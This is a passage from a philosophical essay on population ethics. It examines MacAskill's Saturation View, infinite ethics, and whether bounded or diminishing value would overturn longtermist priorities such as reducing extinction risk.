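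This suggestion supports a much narrower discount than the one MacAskill wants. Two farmers born a thousand years apart may live very similar lives, but neither remembers the other's childhood or carries out the other's plans, so on Parfit's account they are strangers. The discount would therefore reduce the value of a million copies of Alice but hardly affect a million generations of ordinary people. The suggestion also fits badly with applying the formula to experiences, since two strangers can have nearly identical experiences of drinking tea.

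### When near-copies start to count for less

In the toy model, added units start to count for less immediately. The first 6 units of an edge kind are worth 3, and the next 6 add only 1. To avoid this, MacAskill proposes "soft saturation", on which value stays almost proportional to well-being until there are extremely many near-copies.

One way to get this is to set the scale very high. If it took 10³⁶ copies to bring a kind halfway to its ceiling, a population of a few trillion would be nowhere near it. MacAskill's other way is to change the shape of the function:

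φ(x) = x / (1 + x^k)^(1/k)

When k = 1, this is the toy model's function, and with a higher k it stays close to a straight line for longer. The table shows how much value a small increase in intensity adds, compared with the same increase in an empty cell.

| Intensity already there | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 25% | 47% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.05% |

MacAskill compares simple addition to Newton's physics, which is accurate in ordinary conditions and fails only in extreme ones. But a higher k also makes the eventual fall in how much near-copies count much steeper. With k = 10, they go from counting almost fully to counting for almost nothing while their number only quadruples. No obvious feature of those lives explains such a sudden change.

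Pointing out that the trouble arises only with enormous numbers is also a weak defence. The same Forum commenter notes that the Repugnant Conclusion requires enormous numbers too, so MacAskill can't use it against simple addition and then dismiss similar objections to his own view.

A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objects that if many people have already lived in perfect bliss, giving one person the first M&M in history could be better than giving the same bliss to infinitely many more people. In the toy model, once people have about 7,200 units of one edge kind, a single pleasure of 0.01 units in a corner on the far side of the grid can add more than any further amount of that edge kind. Soft saturation would delay this result but not prevent it.

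### Infinite populations

If infinitely many people have good lives, their total well-being is infinite, and saving another life leaves it infinite. The Saturation View gives such a world a finite value, because even infinite intensity can only raise a kind's value to its ceiling. MacAskill can also say that infinitely many copies of one happy life, plus a few happy people of very different kinds, are better than the copies alone. Simple addition makes the two worlds equally good.

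The formula still leaves some ties. Infinitely many people at a well-being of 2 seem better off than infinitely many at 1, but in the toy model both populations fill the same cells completely. More seriously, an infinite and varied universe might already contain every kind of experience infinitely often. If so, nothing anyone did could make the world better or worse. MacAskill accepts that we may well live in such a universe.

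He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. A full region then has infinitesimal room left, so another happy life makes the world better by an infinitesimal amount. That would break the ties, and it needn't leave us indifferent in practice. If there is any non-infinitesimal chance that the universe is finite, the difference our choices could make in that case would outweigh every infinitesimal one. The drawback is that our decisions about saving lives would then depend on what happens if the universe is finite, even if it is probably infinite.

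### Suffering that counts for less

If the same formula applies to bad experiences, the first 60 units of suffering of an edge kind lower the value of the world by 5.45 and the next 60 by only 0.26. In a world with the first 60 units and no joy, adding the other 60 along with 0.3 units of joy of an edge kind would raise the world's value under the formula, even though the new victims would suffer just as much as the earlier ones. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and he sees the difficulty of handling very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. A commenter on Forethought's LessWrong post infers that factory farming would be less bad than many people assume, because so many animals suffer in similar ways.

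Soft saturation would remove that implication if present numbers of animals are far too small to matter, but the implication would remain for a large enough future population.

MacAskill could let suffering add up without limit while keeping the ceiling on joy, but this would bring fanaticism back. A guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss combined with a tiny chance of enough lives that are barely not worth living. Cosmos Institute argues that the only options are to cap suffering or accept fanaticism. MacAskill discusses setting the limit on badness much further from zero than the limit on goodness. More suffering could then accumulate before additional suffering counted for little, but no amount of happiness could make up for some finite amount of varied suffering, which many people would accept.

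He also replies that the same problem arises for every theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get and we should maximise expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain enormous suffering already. A policy would add one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering is great enough, any such theory implies that we should adopt the policy. He is right about this, but it is as much a reason to doubt the other theories as to excuse the problem in his.

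People disagree about whether varied torments are worse than one torment repeated. MacAskill leans towards thinking they are, and suggests that anyone who disagrees could treat all suffering as a single kind. But that would discount more suffering, because even a completely new form of torture would count for less once there was enough suffering of other forms.

### Who draws the map

The results depend on where each kind of experience sits and how far it reaches. In the toy model, 60 units of an edge kind are worth 5.45 and 60 units of a corner kind are worth 3.75, even though people in the corner enjoy life no less. The values differ only because a corner has fewer neighbours.

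MacAskill's answer to the Repugnant Conclusion depends on a more important assumption, that faint pleasures can reach only a limited part of the space. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks the number of distinct experiences may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If so, 10²⁰ barely worthwhile lives could differ enough from one another that together they would be better than ten million excellent ones.

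MacAskill replies that the barely positive range of well-being is tiny compared with everything above it, so it probably contains less variety. This reply is weak because a narrow range of well-being can still include many kinds of experience. For example, a faint smell of rain and a mildly amusing pun are equally slight pleasures but have little else in common.

MacAskill's main defence is to treat kinds and distances "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", and to arrange them to fit our considered judgements, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Cosmos Institute objects that a formula adjusted to a theorist's intuitions will return the theorist's verdicts. Philosophers often and legitimately adjust their theories to fit particular judgements, but MacAskill can't then count avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as independent evidence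 that his arrangement of kinds and distances is right. His case would be stronger if a measure of similarity chosen for other reasons gave the same result.

The formula's results also depend on whether the map shows whole lives or experiences. Comparing whole lives could favour helping people with very unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones, which is a major reason MacAskill prefers to compare experiences. He also leaves the level of well-being out of the definition of a kind, so making someone richer doesn't add variety unless it changes what their life is like.

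### Diminishing value without a ceiling

Another commenter on the newsletter asks why MacAskill uses a ceiling at all. A logarithm also rises more and more slowly, but it never stops rising. If a cell in the toy model were worth ln(1 + x) instead of x/(x + 1), the examples would come out like this:

| Well-being | With a ceiling | With a logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units of one edge kind | 5.45 | 14.39 |
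| 120 units of one edge kind | 5.71 | 18.27 |
| 60 units over four corner kinds | 7.62 | 17.57 |

In both versions, 60 varied units of well-being are better than 60 units of one kind. But with a logarithm, doubling the uniform well-being is enough to make the uniform world better than the varied one, while with a ceiling no amount is enough.

A logarithm brings the Repugnant Conclusion back, as the commenter notes, though the population has to be far larger. Matching the 60 units of the edge kind would take about 1.8 million units of faint pleasure in the centre cell, or nearly 1.8 billion faint pleasures at 0.001 units each. Fanaticism returns too, because a large enough prize can make up for any probability, however small.

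One reason to prefer a ceiling is that it avoids these results. MacAskill's other reason is the intuition that some rich and varied worlds are better than any number of copies of a single life, even an excellent one. This is much stronger than the claim that the millionth copy adds less than the first. People who accept only the weaker claim can use a logarithm, under which each tenfold increase in the number of near-copies of an edge experience adds about 13.8 units of value, however many there already are.

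## Adding up a future that never ends

An endless future can have an infinite total value even if every century adds less than the one before. Suppose humankind never dies out and this century is worth 1. Each later century could be worth half as much as the last (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). The value could instead fall more slowly, to 1/2 in the second century, 1/3 in the third and 1/4 in the fourth. Or every century could be worth 1.

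| Centuries | 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | Just under 2 | 7.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | Just under 2 | 21.3 | 1 billion |
| Endless | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

In the first stream, each new century adds half of the remaining distance to 2, so the total never passes 2. The second stream's total grows without limit, even though its terms also shrink towards zero. This is because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, although each further half takes longer to arrive. As with a person's fading stake in her own future, the total is finite only if value falls fast enough.

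All the longtermist scenarios come to an end, but Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the expected length of the future can be infinite even if we are certain that it will end. Suppose we know that the risk of extinction is the same every century, but not how high it is. We think there is a 1/2 chance that it is 1 in 100, a 1/4 chance that it is 1 in 200, a 1/8 chance that it is 1 in 400, and so on. Humankind would last 100 centuries on average in the first case, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. Each case therefore adds 50 centuries to the expected total, and because there are infinitely many cases, the total is infinite.

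### Why infinite totals cannot guide a choice

Bostrom (2011) points out in *Infinite Ethics* that if the world already contains infinite value, even preventing another Holocaust wouldn't increase the total. A theory on which we should maximise the total would then give us no reason to choose one option over another, which Bostrom calls "infinitarian paralysis". On such a theory, an endless future worth 2 in every century would also be no better than one worth 1 in every century.

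The total may not exist if the future contains infinite bad as well as infinite good. Suppose good centuries worth 1 alternate forever with bad ones worth −1. If we pair each good century with a bad one, the total stays at 0. If we count two good centuries for every bad one, the total grows without limit, and if we count two bad ones for every good one, it falls without limit. Each method eventually counts every century exactly once.

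The order of addition can affect the total even when the terms shrink. In the order given, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... adds up to about 0.69. But Lee, in *A Puzzle about Sums*, explains that the same terms can be reordered to produce any total. To get 10, we add positive terms until the total passes 10, then negative ones until it drops below 10, and repeat. We never run out of either, because the positive terms alone add up without limit, and so do the negative ones. Lee finds it very hard to believe that the weight of a collection of objects could depend on the order in which someone weighs them, and it is just as hard to believe that the value of a future could depend on the order in which we add up its parts.

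### Comparing running totals

The main repair is to compare running totals instead of final totals. One future is better than another if, from some time onwards, its running total is always higher. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001), economists discovered the problem first, philosophers later rediscovered it twice, and each group proposed principles of this kind.

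*Infinite utility* (Jonsson, 2021) gives the example of a society that can either conserve a natural resource or use it up. One person lives in each period. If the society conserves the resource, everyone has a well-being of 2. If it uses the resource up, the first two people have 3 and everyone after them has 1.

| Running total after period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
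| Conserve | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Use up | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Conserving has the higher running total from the fifth period onwards, so it is better, even though both totals are infinite. By the same test, the constant stream is better than 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and making a single person better off makes a future better.

Comparing running totals doesn't let us rank every pair of futures. The stream 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on has running totals of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so it never stays ahead of or behind a stream of zeros. Even when we can rank two futures this way, we learn only which is better, not by how much. Bostrom considers this kind of ranking inadequate because we have to choose under uncertainty. To choose between a guaranteed future and a 60% chance of a better one, we need to know how much better it is.

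Ord measures the difference with hyperreal numbers. If the stream 1, 1, 1 and so on is worth an infinite number ω, then 2, 2, 2 and so on is worth 2ω, and removing one unit from the first stream leaves ω − 1. The stream 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is worth about log ω, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. Ord suggests a value of this order for a scheme by the physicist Freeman Dyson, in which a civilisation lives forever on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer between active periods. But when the running totals of two futures keep overtaking each other, Ord's method can rank them only by using an arbitrary choice that nobody could fully write down.

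### When the order of events matters

Bostrom illustrates a drawback of running totals with a hotel that has infinitely many rooms. In one arrangement, two out of every three guests are happy, and in the other only one in three is. If we add up happiness in order of room number, the first arrangement is better. But the guests could turn the second arrangement into the first just by swapping rooms, since both have infinitely many happy and unhappy guests, so the hotel would improve without anyone becoming happier. This couldn't happen in a hotel with 300 rooms, because 100 happy guests can't fill 200 rooms.

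One response is to insist that order never matters. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that shows what this would cost:

- A: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- B: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

A and B differ only in that the second person has 1 in B and 0 in A, so B seems better. But B is also a reordering of A, since each contains infinitely many ones and zeros. If order never matters, the two are equally good, and helping the second person does not make the outcome better.

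A ranking can ignore order if it doesn't have to rise whenever a single person is made better off. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, prove when we can give every endless stream a number that doesn't depend on order but still goes up if every period improves. We can do so unless the possible levels of well-being include a set ordered like the positive and negative whole numbers, with no highest and no lowest. Such levels cause trouble because if one person is at each level and everybody moves up by one, everyone is better off, but there is still exactly one person at each level, so the result is only a reordering. Where such a ranking exists, it has to treat A and B as equally good, which is a serious drawback in a theory meant to tell us whether to save someone's life.

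Adding up value in a particular order requires deciding what to order. Jonsson describes a world, based on an example by James Cain, in which each person lives for two periods, the first bad and the second better.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −2 | 4 | | | 2 |
| Second person | | −8 | 16 | | 8 |
| Third person | | | −32 | 64 | 32 |
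| Fourth person | | | | −128 | 128 |
| Everyone | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | |

If this goes on forever, every life is good and every period is bad. Adding by period ranks the world below one in which everybody has 0, and adding by person ranks it above. If the third person were the last, period 4 would be worth 64, and both methods would give a total of 42. Jonsson would count each whole life at the person's date of birth. This gives the more plausible result that the world is good, and it still provides an order for adding the lives. But people have no natural order of their own, and *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) proves that without one, no impartial ranking that counts every individual gain can compare all outcomes.

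Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, so a verdict based on running totals could depend on how fast the observer is moving. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* raises this problem and proposes a solution using tools from physics.

### Longtermism in an infinite world

In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) ask whether all this undermines the case for longtermism. They begin with a principle common to nearly every repair. We compare two outcomes by adding up the differences between them at each place where value occurs. If one outcome is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on and the other is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, the differences are −1, 1, 1 and then zeros forever. They add up to 1, so the first outcome is better. The order of addition doesn't matter because only three places differ.

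We can therefore ignore whatever our choice doesn't affect, however much of it there is. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that average utilitarians could do something similar by counting an extra life as good if its welfare is above the average for the infinite population and bad if it is below.

We can probably affect only a finite part of the universe, because no signal travels faster than light and life as we know it will end when the universe runs out of usable energy. Conscious brains might keep forming by chance forever after that, and our actions might alter which ones do. But nobody can predict how, so the probabilities are the same whatever we choose. Tarsney and Wilkinson show that we can therefore leave these brains out of the sum too. The usual longtermist argument then works as if the universe were finite.

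The trouble comes from more speculative possibilities, such as that our descendants might learn to create new universes or run infinitely many computations in a finite time. Preventing extinction would make this slightly more likely, so the decisions longtermists care about most are also the most likely to have predictable infinite effects. If everyone in an infinite population would have a good life, raising the chance that it exists from 50% to 51% is an infinite improvement, which outweighs any finite benefit. That would strengthen the case for longtermism. But if the population would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, making it more likely may be neither better nor worse. *On infinite ethics* similarly identifies the hard problem as comparing one infinite outcome or gamble with another, which giving infinite stakes priority does little to solve.

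Tarsney and Wilkinson provisionally conclude that the longtermist argument still holds wherever our options can be compared. If most options can't be compared, they think we would have good reason to reject the theory of value behind the argument. They still prefer that theory to the alternatives, which include giving less weight to later well-being and ignoring very small probabilities. But they accept that nobody has yet found the right way to extend it to infinite worlds.

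Ignoring very small probabilities could exclude the speculative physics that causes the trouble, but the largest longtermist totals also come from unlikely scenarios. It would be hard to justify a cutoff that excluded new universes but kept the settlement of the galaxy. A ceiling on value would also keep totals finite, as the Saturation View does for infinite populations. Ord thinks it would be rash to change how we value finite futures just because infinite ones are hard to compare. This seems right, so a ceiling needs some other defence.

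### More than one kind of forever

"Forever" can mean different things. Bricker (1985), in *On Living Forever*, argues that someone could live through an unending sequence of years and then have more years after all of them. He imagines time stretching on New Year's Eve, so that the half hour from 11:00 to 11:30 takes a year, the next quarter of an hour takes another year, and so on. Midnight comes only after infinitely many years, but someone alive at 11:00 can still be alive at midnight.

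If she dies a year after midnight, she has lived for infinitely many years, yet her life still has a last one. Someone whose years run 1, 2, 3 and so on has no last year, but never reaches midnight. Bricker therefore separates the wish never to reach a last year from the wish for as many years as possible, and he has both. The second is more ambitious, because the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that some infinities are larger than others and that there is no largest. Bricker thinks that however many years he might live, a life with more years is possible. He therefore treats the second wish as an endless series of wishes, any one of which could come true, but not all of them together.

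Bricker sets Williams's argument aside, suspecting that people who expect to be bored lack imagination or tire too quickly of good things. But his distinction also matters for the repairs. Suppose two lives are identical throughout the first unending sequence of years, but after it one is blissful and the other wretched. Their running totals are equal in every year of that sequence, so a method that uses only those totals can't distinguish between the two lives.

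### From endless time to a billion years

Even if endless existence would be bad or worthless, a very long existence need not be nearly as bad. Similarly, an endless future could be infinitely good without a long one being very good. The table gives the value of several futures in units of the present century's value.

| Value of each century | First billion years | Endless future |
|---|---|---|
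| Halves every century | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 16.7 | Infinitely good |
| Halves every billion years | 7.2 million | 14.4 million |
| 1 for two billion years, then −1 | 10 million | Infinitely bad |
| Always 1 | 10 million | Infinitely good |

The second future is infinitely good if it never ends, but its first billion years together are worth less than 17 centuries like this one. The first billion years of the fourth future are as good as those of a future that never declines, but the whole is infinitely bad if it never ends.

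The same gap appears in Williams's argument, which doesn't establish when boredom would set in, and in the argument that endless time must bring repetition. Even if we could prove that life must eventually get worse, we couldn't work out what a billion years would be worth without knowing when the decline would begin and how fast it would go.

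## What diminishing value does to priorities

A longtermist can accept that later centuries add less value than earlier ones and still give priority to securing them, provided they add enough to make up for the small chance that anyone's efforts will succeed. Whether they do depends on several numbers, so it helps to begin with a case in which we know them all.

### One choice in numbers

Let one unit of value be a good century for ten billion people. Suppose we can spend some money in one of two ways. The first gives the ten billion people alive now a sure gain of 0.001 units, or about five extra good weeks each. The second cuts the risk that humankind dies out this century by one in a million. If humankind survives, it will have another million good centuries.

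If every century counts in full, the cut is worth a millionth of a million units, or 1 unit. That is a thousand times the gain.

Now suppose that N good centuries are worth

V = K × N / (N + K)

The early centuries count almost in full, later ones count less and less, and the total never reaches K. If K is 100, a hundred centuries are worth 50 units, ten thousand are worth 99, and a million are worth 99.99. The cut is then worth about 0.0001, a tenth of the gain.

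This comparison still counts the gain in full, as if the ceiling applied only to the future. If present lives count toward the same total, the value of the gain depends on what happens later. If humankind lasts a million centuries, the total gets so close to the ceiling that the gain adds only about 10⁻¹¹. The gain counts almost in full only if humankind dies out early. If the chance of that is 20%, the gain's expected value is about 0.0002, only twice that of the cut.

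The table adds a higher ceiling and a logarithm, 100 × ln(1 + N/100), which has no ceiling.

| How value adds up | Gain at full rate | Gain in the same total | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every century in full | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Ceiling of 100 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Logarithm | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |

The break-even ceiling is therefore about 1,000 if the gain counts at its full rate, and about 200 if it is added to the same total. If value grows logarithmically, the cut is nearly as good as the gain at its full rate, and more than four times as good as the gain added to the same total. So in this case diminishing value overturns the longtermist priority only if value has a fairly low ceiling or diminishes faster than it does under the logarithm.

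Putting everything into one total has the strange consequence that curing someone's illness today would add about a hundred million times more value if humankind were about to die out than if it were going to flourish. It also makes the gain worth less the safer humankind already is. If the chance of early extinction were 1% instead of 20%, the gain would be worth only 0.00001, and the cut would be better with any ceiling above about 10. Exempting the present from the ceiling would avoid this, but would require explaining why people alive now should get special treatment.

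A ceiling on the total doesn't make a long future worse than a short one. Even with a ceiling of 100, we should choose the million centuries over the gain if we could secure them for certain. The ceiling changes only which gambles are worth taking, but this affects efforts to prevent extinction because they are nearly always gambles.

### Which priorities would change

Greaves and MacAskill's estimates let us repeat this exercise for real spending. We get the implied cut in risk by dividing the number of lives they think $100 would save by the number of future lives they assume. We can then work out how high the ceiling must be for $100 spent on reducing risk to do as much good as $100 spent on bednets, which saves 0.025 lives. The table counts the lives saved by bednets at their full rate and assumes a future long enough to come close to the ceiling.

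| $100 spent on | Implied cut in risk | Break-even ceiling, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | 10⁻¹² | 2.5 |
| Pandemics | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 12,500 |
| Asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 8.3 million |

With a ceiling of 100, bednets would do more good than work on asteroids or pandemics, but less than work on artificial superintelligence. The last result is fragile because it depends on a very speculative estimate. If that estimate is more than 40 times too high, bednets would also do more good than work on superintelligence.

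A ceiling also changes how longtermists should rank their aims. Suppose we could double everyone's well-being throughout the million centuries. In a simple sum this would add another million units, as much as survival itself. With a ceiling of 100 it would add 0.005, so securing survival would matter about 20,000 times more than doubling well-being. Bounded value could therefore be used to defend what Bostrom calls Maxipok, the principle that impartial altruists should care only about reducing existential risk. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers this defence and finds it inadequate. A long future can contain bad things as well as good ones, and, as we shall see, some ceilings make the bad ones matter enormously.

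### Lives that our choices do not affect

So far the total has included only human lives from now on. If it also includes lives elsewhere in the universe, a ceiling may make much less difference. With K at 100 and a 20% chance of early extinction, another 100 units of value elsewhere would make the cut as good as the gain. A thousand civilisations as large as our future one would contain a billion units. With that much value elsewhere, the cut is about a thousand times as good as the gain, the same ratio as in the simple sum. Both options would add very little to the value of such a universe, but the choice between them depends only on which adds more.

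In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make this point in general terms. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humankind can therefore change the universe's total value only slightly, and over such a small range a curve is almost straight. They conclude that a view that puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe is linear in practice.

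That is true of many ceilings but not all. Suppose each further 100 units closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Lives elsewhere then reduce the values of the gain and the cut by the same factor, so in our case the cut stays at about 0.7 times the gain, however many aliens there are. The argument works only if the curve bends so slowly that a million centuries cover only a small part of it. Anyone who believes in a crowded universe has reason to choose such a curve, since on the faster one hardly anything people do could make a noticeable difference. But the slower curve is a further assumption about value, which the size of the universe doesn't establish.

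Tarsney and Thomas reach a similar conclusion about views that don't simply cap the total. On "variable value" views, the value of a population is its average well-being multiplied by a number that rises with its size but levels off, so extra people add less and less. Once a population is very large, the multiplier hardly changes, and new people affect the population's value mainly by changing the average. If Z unaffected people have an average well-being of c, adding n people at a level of w changes the average by about n(w − c)/Z, provided that n is much smaller than Z. So even though these views give extra people diminishing value, the value of adding people to a very large population is roughly proportional to how many are added, with each counting in proportion to the amount by which their well-being exceeds c.

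Whether this matters in practice depends on how many unaffected lives there are. Tarsney and Thomas start with a conservative estimate of 100 billion wild mammals alive at any time, a tenth of which die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, that makes 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. Weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, reduces the figure to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population.

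They then apply average utilitarianism to a choice much like ours. Ten billion people alive today have a well-being of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people would have a well-being of 2. The chance of catastrophe is 50%, and the unaffected lives have an average well-being of 0. The table, based on their results, shows how much well-being each person alive today should be willing to give up, at the margin, for a one-in-a-million cut in the risk.

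| Unaffected lives | Acceptable sacrifice per person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.004 |
| 10²⁰ | 20 |

The gain in our case was 0.001 per person. If there are no unaffected lives, an average utilitarian should prefer that gain to the cut by 500 to 1. If there are 10¹³ unaffected lives, she should prefer the cut by 4 to 1, and if there are 10²⁰, by 20,000 to 1, almost exactly the ratio an additive view implies.

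The result shows that the size of the future can matter enormously to an average utilitarian, but not that she should want that future to happen. If most unaffected lives are small animals' lives, their average well-being is probably close to zero or below it, and our descendants can easily exceed it. If most belong to advanced aliens, Tarsney and Thomas think the average could be anything. If the aliens live better than our descendants, a long human future would lower the average and, on this view, make the universe worse. Variable value views also provide no general figure for how many unaffected lives are enough, because the population at which the multiplier levels off could be arbitrarily large.

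An average utilitarian might count only the people we can still affect, which would exclude the dead and most aliens. Tarsney and Thomas show that average utilitarians who do this can work against one another. Suppose Ada first creates either one person at 0, who dies before Ben acts, or one person at −1, who lives alongside those Ben creates. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ada chooses the person at 0, Ben can ignore that life and will create the one person at 6, which gives an average of 3 from Ada's point of view. If she chooses the person at −1, Ben will create three people to raise the average, and her average is 3.5. So Ada creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which gives Ada 3.75 and Ben 5.

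This is a drawback, though agents who could make binding agreements might avoid it. It is also hard to see why improving the reachable part of the universe should justify making the whole universe worse.

### When a tiny share of misery decides

A ceiling could instead apply to the difference humankind makes, whatever exists elsewhere. This fits a common intuition. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. Many people would say such a future achieves most of what we could hope for. In a simple sum it achieves almost none of that, because humankind might reach about 10²² stars.

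Suppose one star system of utopia brings us halfway to the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more natural to give good and bad things separate curves and then subtract the bad from the good, as the Saturation View does. If humankind settles all 10²² stars, the good side will be very close to its maximum of 1. But if one part in 10²² of that civilisation is as bad as the utopia is good, the bad side is already halfway to its own limit, and the whole future is worth only half of what it could have been.

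If we use the curve x/(x + 1) for both sides, two star systems of misery reduce the value of that future to a third, and ten reduce it to about an eleventh. The other ten billion trillion systems can't compensate, because their value has already reached its limit. Someone who accepts a low ceiling of this kind still has to worry about the far future. Her main concern should be to keep a vast civilisation almost completely free of misery, which is much harder than ensuring it survives.

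She could avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would be halfway to the best possible if it also contained one star system of utopia, and no better than extinction if it didn't. Moorhouse and MacAskill reasonably find it strange that such a small change could make so much difference.

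Both versions also require us to assess humankind's contribution separately from everything else. As a result, they can favour one option even when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of overall value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Someone who wants the world to go as well as possible has no obvious reason to choose the first option.

### A disagreement about how much survives

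MacAskill and Tyler John, a philosopher who advises philanthropists, disagreed about whether longtermism survives if value diminishes. Their exchange took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). A user called OscarD had suggested that a good future is more likely to be close to the best possible if value is not linear in resources. MacAskill agreed that a ceiling on value would have this effect. He added that a simple sum implies we should give up a guaranteed utopia in our solar system for a gamble with a one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society across all the stars we could reach, and near-term extinction otherwise. This seemed to him the worst problem facing classical utilitarianism.

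John asked whether MacAskill would still object if no risk were involved, since this kind of adding up seems important to the case for longtermism. MacAskill answered that he was worried about more than tiny chances, and that he also found it problematic to give up the utopia for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. But he thought the future could hold much more value than the present century even if value isn't linear in the number of happy people, so diminishing value weakens the case a bit, but "nowhere near enough for longtermism to not go through". John objected that one could think it great to have a trillion people and no better to have more, but that this would be "a really weird thing to have written in the stars". He asked what a more sensible view would look like. MacAskill had already said that he had no positive view he was excited about.

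If each of John's trillion people lives for a century, together they make up 100 units, the same as the ceiling in our case. With that ceiling, MacAskill is right that the future holds far more value than the present. But a hundred times more is too little to justify a one-in-a-million cut in risk or, on the figures above, pandemic preparedness. His confidence is justified only if the ceiling is high or the available cuts in risk are large for their cost.

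John's complaint is strongest against a sudden cutoff, where the trillionth person is the last one who matters. A smooth curve avoids that, but it still needs a scale, and it is hard to say why value should be halfway to its ceiling after a hundred centuries instead of a hundred thousand. David Manheim suggested one possible source for a scale when he asked how much less many nearly identical lives are worth than very different ones. If diminishing value comes from repetition, the scale depends on how many kinds of life are worth having.

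Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, defended the modest utopia for a different reason. It would give most people now alive what they want for themselves and those they love, and Gloor doubted that other considerations should completely outweigh this. On that view, the solar system could be enough even if total value had no upper limit.

### Not knowing whether there is a ceiling

Most people will be unsure about these questions. Suppose we give 1% credence to the simple sum and 99% to a ceiling of 100 that covers everything. If both views assign the same value to the first good century, we can average the figures in the earlier table, weighted by credence. The cut is then worth about 0.01 and the gain about 0.0002. That makes the cut nearly 50 times as valuable, so the simple sum determines which we should prefer even though we think it is almost certainly false.

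We could instead assume that extinction would destroy the same amount of value on both views. The million centuries are then worth about 100 units on either view, and on the simple sum each century is worth only 0.0001. The cut is again worth 0.0001, and the gain is worth 0.0002 times our credence in the ceiling. The cut is therefore worth more than the gain only if that credence is below about 50%.

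Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this second way of comparing the views because it depends on how large a future is possible. In the 1920s, astronomers began to discover that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone comparing the views this way would then have had to give the simple sum less than a billionth of its previous weight in any choice with effects of a fixed size. That seems absurd, because evidence that there is more to gain should not make us ignore the view on which the gain matters most.

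They tentatively suggest that views without a ceiling should carry more weight when we choose among options that are all better than extinction. This is awkward for anyone who adopted a ceiling to avoid fanaticism, which lets tiny chances of huge outcomes determine what we should do, because now a tiny credence in a view with huge numbers determines it.

### What it costs to reject longtermism

Some critics of longtermism think we can reject it on moral grounds without looking closely at the facts. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) argues that they would have to give up principles that are hard to deny. Wilkinson assumes, in the critics' favour, that we can always be certain of helping everyone alive now, while attempts to help the far future have at most a one-in-1,000 chance of success. Wilkinson also assumes that success would change which people are born, so no future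 person would be better off than they would otherwise have been. In-Principle Longtermism is the claim that, even under these assumptions, some attempt to help the far future would be better than some sure benefit to present people.

In a case without risk, one option gives a woman alive now a well-being of 1 and leaves two future people at 0. The other leaves her at 0 but gives two different future people 1 each. A third outcome has the same people as the first option, but the woman and one of the future people have 1 and the other has 0. It is better than the first option because one person gains and nobody loses. It is as good as the second if it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. In that case, the second option, which favours the future, is better than the first. Critics can deny that identities are irrelevant, but Wilkinson shows that a similar argument works with the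 weaker assumption that we can always compare outcomes containing the same number of people.

The next stage of the argument adds risk in small steps. It starts with a great future that is certain. Each step makes the chance of success very slightly lower but the future one in which everyone is vastly better off, until the chance is one in 1,000. If every step is an improvement, the final gamble is better than the certain benefit to people now. A critic who accepts that "better than" is transitive can stop the sequence only by accepting what Wilkinson calls Timidity, the view that it can be right to give up an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid a tiny extra risk.

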